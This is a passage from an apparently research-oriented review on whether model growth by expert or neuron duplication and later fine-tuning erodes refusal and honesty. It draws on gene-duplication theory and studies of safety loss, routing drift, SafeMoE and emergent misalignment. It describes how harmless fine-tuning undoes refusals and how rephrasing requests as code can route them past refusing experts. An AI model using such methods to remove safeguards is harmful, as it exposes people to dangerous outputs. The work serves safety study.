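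Adding more refusals to the text would not fully solve this. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if the weights moved slightly, not how much worse the model would be without the expert. Once a model predicts refusals well, its gradients on them are small, so an expert could be essential to refusing and still score low.

This blind spot is an inference from the formula, and nobody is known to have tested it. Research on pruning, which removes experts instead of copying them, offers some indirect support. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose which experts of gpt-oss-20b to keep by running sample text through the model. They suggest that general sample text favours general experts over specialists. The model pruned using mathematics problems scored 0.408 on a mathematics test and 0.585 on a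 general knowledge test, compared with 0.389 and 0.617 for the model pruned using general web text. These differences are modest, and they chose experts using a different score, based on how well a smaller set of experts reproduces each layer's output. They did not test refusals.

Copies of higher-ranked experts may also displace an expert that has no extra copies, as happened to expert B in the earlier example. The risk is greatest for an expert that helps produce refusals but usually ranks low among those selected.

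How much this matters depends on whether models have dedicated safety experts, which is disputed. If refusal is concentrated in a few experts that do little else of importance, a score based on general text could pass over them. If routing follows topic, a request about making a poison goes to the experts that handle ordinary chemistry, which may score high enough on general text to be copied. The problem arises only when a model is grown after safety training, so it did not affect Dwivedi and colleagues or InfiX AI, who grew their models during pretraining.

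A developer could check for the blind spot before copying anything by ranking the experts twice, once by their usual score on general text and once by how much switching each one off changes the model's refusals. If the experts that matter most for refusals also rank near the top on general text, the usual score is good enough for that model.

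## What does the theory of duplicated genes predict for refusal and honesty?

Biologists have studied duplicated genes for more than fifty years. A genome sometimes gains a second copy of a gene, and the two copies change separately over many generations, much as copied neurons, layers or experts can during continued training. The theory can suggest what might happen to refusal and honesty in a grown model, but it is not evidence that it does happen.

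### A spare copy is free to change

In *Evolution by Gene Duplication* (1970), the geneticist Susumu Ohno argued that natural selection mainly prevents genes from changing. When an organism has only one copy of an important gene, selection removes mutations that break it, so the gene can't pass through a broken state on the way to a new function. If the gene is duplicated, one copy performs the original function while the other accumulates "formerly forbidden mutations" and may eventually do something new.

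A gene copy that is free to change can also break. In the chapter *Duplication for the Sake of Producing More of the Same*, Ohno imagines a genome with three copies of a gene. An animal inherits one genome from each parent, so it has six copies. If a mutation breaks one of the three, an animal that inherits the mutation from both parents still has four working copies. A second such mutation leaves two. Neither loss harms the animal, so selection doesn't remove either mutation. Selection starts to preserve the gene only when the genome has one working copy left.

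Ohno thought a spare copy of a gene was more likely to break than to become a new gene. In *An Argument for the Genetic Simplicity of Man and other Mammals*, Ohno (1972) notes that random changes to one letter of DNA leave the protein unchanged, alter one of its building blocks or cut it short in the ratio 6:17:1. About one change in 24 therefore cuts the protein short, which usually makes it useless. After 20 random changes, a spare copy has a 43% chance of having avoided all such cuts. Selection protects the copy only if the organism needs it, so to survive it has to become useful in a new way fairly soon.

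### How partial losses can preserve both copies

If Ohno's account were complete, most duplicates would disappear within a few million years. Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999) point out in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* that far more survive. In the frog *Xenopus laevis*, about half of the duplicated genes have lasted 30 million years, and in maize 72% have lasted 11 million.

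The duplication-degeneration-complementation model explains how both copies of a duplicated gene can survive. Many genes have several functions, such as acting in different tissues, and separate stretches of DNA control them. A mutation can therefore destroy one function and leave the rest intact. If the two copies lose different functions, the organism needs both, and selection then preserves both. This process, called subfunctionalization, requires no beneficial mutation.

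The process seems to have happened to a gene in zebrafish. In mice and chickens, the gene *En1* is active in the developing forelimb and in certain neurons of the hindbrain and spinal cord. Zebrafish have two copies, one active in the fin bud, which corresponds to the forelimb, and the other in the neurons. The simplest explanation is that the ancestral gene was active in both places and each copy lost its activity in a different one, although Force and colleagues say a definitive test would have to identify the stretches of DNA responsible.

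The chance of this outcome follows from a short calculation. Suppose a gene has *f* functions, all of them essential, and each is equally likely to disappear from either copy. Once one copy has lost a function, the other must keep it, because an organism without it would die. The chance that the first copy loses all *f* functions is (1/2)^*f*, and the chance that the second does is the same. The chance that one of them loses everything is therefore 2 × (1/2)^*f* = (1/2)^(*f*−1), and the chance that both keep something is

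P = 1 − (1/2)^(*f*−1).

This is 0 for one function, 0.5 for two and 0.875 for four. A 2023 review, *Models for the retention of duplicate genes and their biological underpinnings*, gives the same formula and adds a condition that matters for refusal: the functions must be modular, so that a mutation can disable one without damaging the others.

The formula gives an upper limit because it leaves out mutations that disable a whole copy at once, which Force and colleagues include in their full model. For a gene with five functions, the simple formula gives a chance of 0.94. If mutations destroy each function 30% as often as they destroy a whole copy, the chance falls to 0.30. If they do so 10% as often, it falls to about 0.1.

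The model also depends on selection to preserve every function. *Local network growth* (2026), a study of how biological networks grow, describes a simulation with this rule built in. After duplicating a node, the program may delete one of two redundant links but never both. The rule is reasonable for genes, since losing both links could kill the organism. It holds for refusals only if training penalizes a model that has stopped refusing.

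### The four fates

Together, the two theories give four possible fates for a pair of duplicates. Each has a rough counterpart in a grown model:

| Fate | In genes | In a grown model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one copy | Mutations disable one copy and the other does all the work | One copy stops contributing to refusals |
| Subfunctionalization | Each copy keeps part of the old function | One copy supports refusals about weapons, the other about fraud |
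| Neofunctionalization | One copy keeps the old function and the other acquires a new one | One copy supports refusals while the other adapts to computer code |
| Retained redundancy or dosage | Both copies keep the same function | Both copies support the same refusals |

The last fate is the hardest to explain, because it is not obvious why selection would preserve a spare copy. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, treat the survival of identical copies as a theoretical problem for this reason. According to *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, protection against mutations is too small an advantage to preserve both copies by itself, unless the population is exceptionally large or the mutation rate is exceptionally high.

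One solution is dosage, where the organism needs the combined output of all the copies. Ohno's example is the frog *Xenopus*, which has about 450 copies of a pair of genes for ribosomal RNA, a molecule that cells need in huge amounts. Another is overlap, where the DNA that controls one function lies inside the DNA that controls two others, so a mutation can't remove the first function without harming the others. Force and colleagues show that both copies can then keep the first function indefinitely.

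Lasting redundancy occurs in humans, but it isn't common. In *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2026) disabled pairs of duplicated genes in human cells. They counted two genes as compensating for each other if losing both harmed the cells more than the two separate losses would predict. Of 678 pairs, 42 showed compensation in at least one of two cell lines, and only 12 showed it in both. When Shen and colleagues combined their results with earlier screens, 99 of 2,168 pairs showed compensation in most of the cell lines tested.

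When a neuron is copied exactly, each of the two copies supplies half of the original contribution. Removing one halves the total, so the pair resembles dosage-sensitive genes. Copied experts can instead be redundant, like two working copies of a gene. If a router selects only one of two identical experts and gives it the full weight, that expert supplies the whole contribution.

### An experiment with glowing bacteria

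Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) tested Ohno's argument in *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*. They gave *E. coli* bacteria either one or two working copies of a gene for a protein that glows both green and blue. The bacteria with one working copy also carried a disabled copy, so that both groups had equally long DNA. They then put the genes through five rounds of random mutation and selection. In the main experiment, they selected the cells that glowed brightest in green, keeping the top 60% in the first round and the top 0.01% in the last three.

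Duplication helped preserve the glow at first. After the first round of mutation, 73.7% of the single-copy variants had stopped glowing, compared with 59% of the double-copy variants. That is close to the 55% (0.74²) expected if the two copies fail independently.

The protection did not last. One copy was inactive in 38% of the double-copy cells after one round and in 81% after four. Green fluorescence also rose no faster in the double-copy populations after the researchers adjusted for their brighter start. Ohno was right that a second copy makes damage more tolerable, but in this experiment one copy usually became inactive before it could contribute anything new.

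The experiment also tested for subfunctionalization. When a single protein has to do two jobs, improving it for one may make it worse at the other, an adaptive conflict that Tomanek (2024) explains in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*. Mihajlovic and colleagues selected some populations for both green and blue, expecting one copy to specialize in each color, but they found no such specialization.

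These results may depend on the setup. The researchers used high mutation rates and intense selection, and a single mutation could make the protein much greener, so a second copy offered little advantage. In a commentary on the experiment with Herbert Mainero (2023), Yolanda Schaerli, one of the researchers, predicted that strong selection from the first round would have left fewer copies inactive, and suggested that alternating selection between green and blue might make the copies specialize.

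### When a second copy is worth its cost

Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, asks when a brain should keep two copies of a circuit. In the model, a circuit performs several tasks and fails at each with probability ε. Success at a task is worth 1. Running one copy costs ĉ(1 − ε) per task, and coordinating two copies costs a further *c*. The net value per task is

one copy: (1 − ε) − ĉ(1 − ε)

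two copies: (1 − ε²) − 2ĉ(1 − ε) − *c*.

The term ε² appears because two copies fail only when both make an error. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that two copies are better when

(1 − ε)(ε − ĉ) > *c*.

Seoane sets *c* to 0.1 and draws a phase diagram, which shows the best arrangement for each combination of the other values. If ĉ is 0.05 and the circuit fails 30% of the time, the left side is 0.175, so two copies are better. If it fails 10% of the time, the left side is 0.045 and one copy is better, because a circuit that reliable gains too little from a backup to justify having one.

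The value changes linearly as parts of a copy switch on, so it is always best to switch on all of the copy or none of it. The diagram therefore has no region where the best choice is one full copy plus a partial backup.

Seoane then makes the tasks pay off only if all of them succeed. With five tasks, an error rate of 20%, and both costs, ĉ and *c*, set to 0.1, one copy is worth 0.72 per task and two are worth 0.70 when the tasks are independent. When the tasks depend on each other, one copy succeeds at all five only 33% of the time, while two copies do so 82% of the time. After costs, one copy is worth 0.25 and two are worth 0.56, so interdependence makes the second copy worthwhile. It also creates a region of the diagram where even one copy costs more than it earns.

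Refusal may resemble the interdependent case, since a model has to recognize a harmful request, begin a refusal and maintain it for the rest of the reply. But a backup copy adds no reliability until it diverges from the original, because identical copies fail on the same inputs. If each copy fails with probability ε, both fail together with probability ε, instead of the ε² expected if their failures were independent.

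The costs differ too. Developers pay for computation, but the training loss normally doesn't include that cost. If ĉ and *c* are both zero, two copies are always at least slightly better than one, but the gain is only 0.0099 for a refusal that already fails just 1% of the time.

### How far genes resemble networks

The comparison treats training loss as the counterpart of natural selection and weight updates as the counterpart of mutations. It has some mathematical support. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes as

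Δθ = **M****f** + **b** + ξ.

θ stands for an organism's traits or a network's weights, and **f** is the slope of performance with respect to them. **M** rescales that slope, **b** covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, **M** describes how the traits vary across a population, while in training the optimizer determines it. Frank calls the equation a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show that duplicates have the same fates in both systems.

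Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved a closer link in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They change all of a network's weights by small random amounts with standard deviation σ. If the loss does not rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes the test stricter. On average, the weights then move as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, which is 0.005 when σ = 0.01 and β = 100. Random mutation and selection can thus imitate training, even with only one network.

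The match fails for parts that selection does not act on. In the procedure used by Whitelam and colleagues, a weight that has no effect on the loss still drifts, typically by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 after 10,000 steps with σ = 0.01. Under ordinary gradient descent, the same weight has zero gradient and stays where it is. Unused weights therefore mostly do not decay the way unused genes do under continuing mutation. An exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If it shrinks them by 0.001% per step, an unused weight loses about 10% of its size in 10,000 steps.

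The greater danger to a refusal comes from weights that the model also uses for something else. Gradients point toward lower loss, while mutations are random, so a copied part of a network should be more likely than a duplicated gene to gain a new use (neofunctionalization) and less likely to break for no benefit. This does not make refusals safer, because an update that makes the model better at coding can overwrite a refusal that the loss doesn't measure.

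When some animals in a population lose an essential function, others that still have it outlive them, so the population keeps the function. Training normally continues from a single set of weights, so if the model's ability to refuse is damaged, there is no intact version to replace it. A developer can partly make up for this by saving the model at several points, testing each version and keeping the safest.

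The copies in a network also affect each other more directly than duplicated genes do. According to *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors*, the major models of gene duplication assume that the products of the two genes do not interact. Copied neurons and layers contribute to the same residual stream, so each one's gradient depends on the other's output. Copied neurons can even receive identical updates, which has no counterpart in genes.

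Ohno described how animals can use duplicated genes in different tissues, which is roughly comparable to routing in an MoE model. For example, one version of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase is the main form in skeletal muscle, which often runs short of oxygen, and another is the main form in the heart. Because animals use the two genes differently, selection acts on them differently and they diverge. But a router assigns each token to experts separately, and continued training can change how it assigns them.

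### Prediction 1: a disposition that training never exercises is unprotected in both copies

Both theories assume that selection preserves the old function in at least one copy. If continued training includes no harmful requests, that assumption fails for refusals. Suppose training has a 50% chance of destroying each copy's contribution to one type of refusal. If it damages the copies independently, there is a 25% chance that it destroys both contributions. A model with four such types would then have a 0.75⁴, or 32%, chance of keeping all four. If the copies always fail together, the chance is 0.5⁴, or 6%, the same as with a single copy. Real copies probably fall in between, because they train on similar text.

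A model may keep an unprotected disposition, since unused weights can stay unchanged. Honesty is unprotected in the same way, because ordinary text trains a model to predict true statements but rarely to stick to what it believes when a user would prefer a falsehood.

To test the prediction, a developer could grow a safety-trained model exactly and then train two versions of it for the same length of time, one on general text alone and the other on the same text with examples of safe behavior mixed in (safety replay). The prediction is wrong if the first version refuses and stays honest as reliably as the second after training has substantially changed both copies of the relevant parts. That result might mean that refusal shares weights with abilities that general text exercises, much as overlapping DNA preserves a gene's function.

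### Prediction 2: refusal may split by topic, so that both copies become necessary

If refusals about weapons, drugs, hacking and fraud were four separate functions, the formula would give an 87.5% chance that each copy keeps at least one. That figure is only an illustration, because it assumes that training exercises all four functions and can remove one without affecting the others, and that the losses are random. If a single mechanism produces every refusal, *f* is 1 and no split by topic is possible. Honesty might split by situation, with one copy helping the model admit its mistakes and the other helping it disagree with a user.

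Both copies can also become necessary without any division by topic. Force and colleagues call this quantitative subfunctionalization. Suppose the model refuses when the combined signal reaches 3, and each copy first contributes 3. If both weaken to 1.6, the total of 3.2 is still enough, but neither copy is enough alone. The model's replies would not change until a developer removed one copy to save memory.

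To test the prediction, researchers could switch off each copy in turn and measure refusals separately for each topic. If the copies had split the topics, refusals would fail on different topics depending on which copy was off. The test has to compare copies of the same parent, because experts that differed before growth may already have handled different topics. The prediction is only that a split may occur, so one negative result would not refute it. Refuting it would require testing many grown models whose continued training included refusals on all the topics, and finding that the copies never divided the topics more than chance would explain.

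### Prediction 3: if one copy keeps the disposition and the other changes, safety depends on routing

In neofunctionalization, one copy of a gene keeps the old function while the other gains a new one. That is enough if the organism still uses the intact copy where it needs the old function. In an MoE model, the router has to send harmful requests to the copy that still refuses them. Suppose for simplicity that each request goes entirely to one of two copies, and that the intact copy refuses 99% of harmful requests and the changed one 40%. If the router sends 90% of harmful requests to the intact copy, the model refuses 93% of them. If an attacker rewrites the requests to look like programming questions and the router then sends only 50% to the intact copy, the model refuses only about 70%, with the same weights.

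*Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling* (2025) analyzed 926,814 duplications across 143 organisms. In 86% of them, the two copies had changed at similar rates. In the other 14%, one copy had changed significantly faster, and the slower one tended to keep the old function. This suggests, by analogy, that the expert whose weights have moved least since growth would be the first place to look for the parent's refusals or honesty.

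A developer could test the prediction by forcing the router to choose one copy and then the other, with all other weights fixed. The prediction is wrong if the copies now behave differently on other tasks but the model refuses equally often and is equally honest with either copy. The prediction does not apply to dense models, where both copies process every token and their combined contribution determines the result.

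### Prediction 4: copies that stay redundant make refusal harder to lose

The bacteria with two working copies of the gene were more likely to keep glowing after a round of mutation, because one copy could still work if the other failed. Two experts that each support the same refusals could similarly protect those refusals during later training, and two parts that each support honest answers could protect honesty.

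Two copies can protect a disposition only if they are different enough that one update doesn't damage both, but similar enough that either can do the job alone. One update can damage both copies if they are identical, and neither can do the whole job if they have divided it. In the bacteria, most pairs had stopped being redundant within four rounds. If networks behave similarly, any protection would be greatest after the copies separate and before one of them loses the disposition or takes on another function.

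A test could use the same control as Mihajlovic and colleagues. A developer would take a grown model, confirm that either copy alone supports refusals, and make a second version in which one copy stays switched off. The developer would then train both versions on the same data, which would contain no refusals. The prediction is wrong if the version with two working copies stops refusing harmful requests as soon as the version with one does. The same experiment could check honesty if a test of lying under pressure replaced the harmful requests.

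## Does further training after growth weaken refusal and honesty?

Further training often weakens refusals, even in models that haven't been grown. Developers nearly always train a model after growing it, so a grown model could lose its refusals because of that training rather than the copying. There is less evidence on honesty, and it is more mixed.

### Harmless training data can undo refusals

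In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that a safety-trained model could become more willing to answer harmful requests after a short round of training on ordinary, harmless examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little training this takes. They used the public chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained them on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then measured attack success on plain harmful requests, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%:

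| Model and training method | Attack success: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

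LoRA saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Continued training after growth usually changes all the weights, so it is closer to the training in the other two rows.

Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Training one version of Llama on about 10,000 more examples of refusals lowered its attack success rate to 0%, but further training on the same 100 harmless examples raised it to 59.6%.

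Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples and scored close to chance after 5,000, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Few developers would accept a loss that large, so these runs probably exaggerate the effect of careful training. The LoRA results are better evidence that refusals can weaken while a model keeps most of its general ability. After 5,000 examples, Llama had lost only about 3 points on MMLU but answered 44.8% of the harmful requests.

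The content of the training data matters too. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 points on average. Training on a version that kept the text of the problems but asked the models only to copy information from it changed the rate by 0.05 points. So training on harmless data does not always weaken refusal, even when the data contains no refusals.

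### Why refusals disappear so quickly

One common explanation is that some harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. The attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so this filtering reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

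Their explanation is that the model still recognizes a harmful request, but this recognition no longer controls the reply. They call this a failure of routing, although these models are dense and have no router. To look for this failure, they converted the residual stream after each layer into predicted words, and compared the signal for the strongest refusal word with the signal for the strongest compliance word. In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal signal overtook the compliance signal in the late layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still rose through those layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

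Guo and colleagues place the change mainly in the last layers, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They measured how much small changes in each weight matrix would affect the probability of a refusal. In the last layer's MLP, this sensitivity rose 11.2 times after the harmless training, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. But this sensitivity grows whenever a model becomes less likely to refuse, so the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues also replaced the damaged model's residual stream after the last layer with the safety-trained model's, which restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. That stream contains nearly everything that determines the next word, so the replacement would have worked almost as well if the damage had been in an earlier layer.

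The ease of recovery is stronger evidence that the model can still identify what is harmful. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with extra safety training, without changing any weights.

### Chemistry training and safety replay

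A few safety examples can also prevent the loss if the developer mixes them into the training from the start. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, on models they had built to study whether values learned early last longer. They trained five models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For three of the models, they added short comments to about 10% of the documents. The comments were written in the voice of an assistant that follows a list of principles, or constitution. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and the third in both. The other two models were trained without the comments, and one of these did not learn from harmful documents either. All five then had the same post-training, in which a tenth of the 300,000 conversations were about safety.

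Minder and colleagues next trained each model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. The models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining had no clear advantage. When the researchers added 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model.

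Separate tests measured values, using multiple-choice questions about the constitution and moral dilemmas in which one action was risky or deceptive. Chemistry training lowered these scores in all five models too, but the models that had seen the comments from the beginning still scored highest. Safety replay restored the scores. The replayed answers also expressed the assistant's principles, which may be why they helped with values as well as refusals.

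The size of the fall in values is uncertain because, after the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer with a single letter. Minder and colleagues had to begin each answer for them and score what followed. Comparing models trained with and without replay is more reliable than comparing them with the models before chemistry training.

When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the residual stream, every model became vulnerable to harmful requests, but the models with early comments still made better choices in the dilemmas than the others. A grown model could therefore lose its refusals and keep its stated values, so the two need separate tests.

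### Does alignment from pretraining last longer?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that good behavior persisted much more strongly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, covering deception, flattery, power-seeking and similar risks. The model trained on the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without them. After both models had the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

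The rates of bad choices stayed about the same while the finished models trained on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates were also stable in the models without the added documents, so the experiment shows that the good behavior lasted, but not that learning it in pretraining made it last.

The results may differ from those of the chemistry experiment because of the data. Tice and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions in the further training and tested in the same format, whereas the chemistry training made models worse at answering such questions at all. In this experiment, Tice and colleagues also did not test refusals, which the chemistry training damaged most clearly.

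A third approach teaches the model during pretraining to check its own text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each passage of the training text. They then trained the resulting 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The attack success rate stayed at zero if they mixed in 30 examples from post-training and made each reply begin with the safety check. Without those two measures, it rose to 20.75%. With both measures, a model that had learned the checks only in post-training also withstood the mathematics training. Learning the checks during pretraining made a clear difference only when the further training contained harmful examples.

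These results give some reason to start safety training early, but not to skip it later. A developer who grows a public model usually can't change its pretraining anyway.

### How training changes the routing of harmful requests

In an MoE model, further training can change both the experts and the router's choice among them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, argue that safety depends on certain experts and that training sends harmful requests elsewhere. They call this change safety routing drift. If the router originally gives expert *i* the weight *p*ᵢ for a harmful request, and gives it *q*ᵢ after further training, the drift is

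d = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose a layer has two experts, which originally receive weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The drift is 0 if the weights do not change, 0.19 if they become 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.83 if they become 0.2 and 0.8.

Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of each harmful request in three MoE models. They trained the models either on 5,500 harmless Alpaca examples or on 5,000 conversation summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and harmful answers increased together in both cases, and both increased more with the harmful examples. The strong correlation doesn't establish that drift caused the harmful answers, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with their increase.

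The SafeMoE defence directly penalizes drift in how the model routes harmful requests. Before training, the developer records how the original model routes 100 such requests. Ordinary training then alternates with short rounds of correction, which reduce the average drift over all the requests and layers. The method needs only the requests and the original model, not examples of good answers, so it could suit a developer who has no access to the original safety data.

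The temperature, τ, determines which experts the penalty protects most. The method divides the router's scores by τ before converting them to weights. With τ = 0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06, so the penalty depends mostly on the highest-ranked expert. Kim and colleagues chose the lowest τ that reduced performance on the new task by no more than about 1%.

For the models trained on summaries and harmful examples, the shares of harmful requests answered unsafely were:

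| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | With safe examples added | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 25% | 1% |

SafeMoE added about 2% to the training time. It was less effective when OLMoE was trained to write database queries, where it reduced unsafe answers from 64% to 17%. When five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, were trained on 500 purely harmful examples, ordinary training raised their rates of unsafe answers to between 67% and 84%, while SafeMoE kept them between 2% and 8%. When training changed all of OLMoE's weights, 2% of its answers were unsafe with SafeMoE, compared with 58% without it.

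Adding safe examples worked less well here than safety replay did in the chemistry experiment, probably because the chemistry data contained no harmful examples to counteract. The main tests of SafeMoE all included harmful examples, so they measure how well it resists an attack but not how much it would help after ordinary continued training.

SafeMoE's success also doesn't prove that routing alone determines safety. To keep a router's choices the same, training has to keep the residual stream similar for harmful requests, and that could preserve refusals by itself. In OLMoE, routing drift was greatest in the upper layers, and penalizing it only in the upper half of the model worked about as well as penalizing it everywhere. But a penalty in the upper half can also influence the many earlier layers that the stream passes through first. The *RARE* study, discussed earlier with safety experts,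 found that safety behavior could change substantially while routing barely changed, so stable routing doesn't guarantee stable safety behavior.

### Emergent misalignment in MoE models

Some harmful training makes a model misbehave far beyond the subject it was trained on, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to recommend violence or express a wish for power in unrelated conversations.

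A workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, reports less emergent misalignment in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their experts for each token. The researchers trained Mixtral-8x7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. If sparsity itself protects a model, expert upcycling should help, because doubling the number of experts while using the same number per token halves the share in use. But three models are very few for a correlation, and these three came from different developers and differ in much more than sparsity.

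By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that larger models tended to become more misaligned when trained on insecure code (correlation of 0.67 with total parameters). They tested 12 open models, comparing each with a version trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both runs, and both are MoE models. Growth adds parameters, but a newly grown model hasn't learned anything new from them, so the correlation may not apply to it.

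The amount of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps and was not yet measurably more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend testing models at several points during training and stopping early. Stopping early is harder after growth, because the copies need long training to become useful.

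Tice and colleagues further trained their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. All of the models became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on the most examples of good AI behavior.

### What happens to honesty and truthfulness

No published study appears to have measured whether a model still says what it believes after the kind of long training that follows growth. Most of the closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so it tests whether a model's answers are true rather than whether they match what the model believes.

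Scores on this test sometimes fall after harmless training, but usually by much less than refusals do. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) reports scores for three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters before and after LoRA training on healthcare, legal or financial text. The score is the share of probability a model gives to true answers. Gemma-2 2B's score fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after healthcare training, but by no more than 0.016 after legal training. TinyLlama's score changed by 0.02 or less in every case. Gemma started with the highest score, so it also had the most room to fall.

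The style of the training text may also matter. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports lower TruthfulQA scores after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Training on ordinary Reddit posts lowered the scores by a similar amount, so the decline was not specific to text written by AI.

False statements in the training text can change a model's answers directly. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts. The models chose the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, and more than 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. A model that names Marseille as the capital of France after such training has become less accurate, but it may still be honest.

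*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measured honesty directly. It reports that adding 1% of misaligned examples to ordinary training data lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 25% compared with the original model, and by more than 30% compared with a model trained on the ordinary data alone. The second drop is larger, so the ordinary training must have raised the score slightly. That is mildly reassuring, although the score might also rise if a model became more evasive.

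Honesty and other good behavior don't necessarily fail together. Schreiber and Goldstein found significantly lower truthfulness in 13 of their training runs on insecure code and broader misalignment in 7, but only 5 runs showed both. A developer who checks only for harmful answers could miss a decline in truthfulness.

### Prediction 1: a disposition that training never exercises

The first prediction from the theory of duplicated genes was that refusal would be unprotected in both copies if continued training contained no harmful requests. The chemistry experiment closely resembles the proposed test. Refusals weakened in the version trained on new material alone and survived in the version trained with safety replay. This supports the assumption behind the prediction but is not evidence about copies, since Minder and colleagues did not duplicate any part of their models.

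The assumption fails for some dispositions and some kinds of training. In Tice and colleagues' scenarios, models still made good choices after training on 728 million tokens that did not obviously exercise that behavior, and Yan and colleagues' copying exercise barely affected refusals.

The results also suggest a weakness in how the theory describes loss. It assumes each copy can break separately, so a second copy improves the chances that one survives. Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal survived but a stronger compliance signal overrode it. Suppose refusal has a strength of 3 and compliance a strength of 2, so the model refuses. After exact copying, each of the two copies of the refusal signal contributes 1.5, and the total is still 3. If further training raises compliance to 4, the model complies although neither copy has changed, so having a spare copy would not help.

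Ordinary skills and refusals also appear to share parts of the network. Yan and colleagues identified neurons important for safety and found that mathematics training changed these neurons' activity more than that of comparison neurons. If both copies of such a neuron process the same mathematics problems, they will tend to change together, so the second copy would add little protection.

### Prediction 3: one intact copy and one changed copy

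The third prediction was that if one copy keeps the disposition and the other changes, safety depends on which copy the router selects. Kim and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Further training caused the router to send harmful requests to different experts than before, and penalizing this shift greatly reduced harmful answers, even when training could also change the experts' weights.

They did not test the prediction directly, which would mean sending the same request to one copy and then to the other. Their experts were not pairs of copies with a known common parent, and the penalty affected more than the router. Dense models also lose refusals under similar training, so routing can't be the only cause. At best, the prediction describes an additional way an MoE model can fail.

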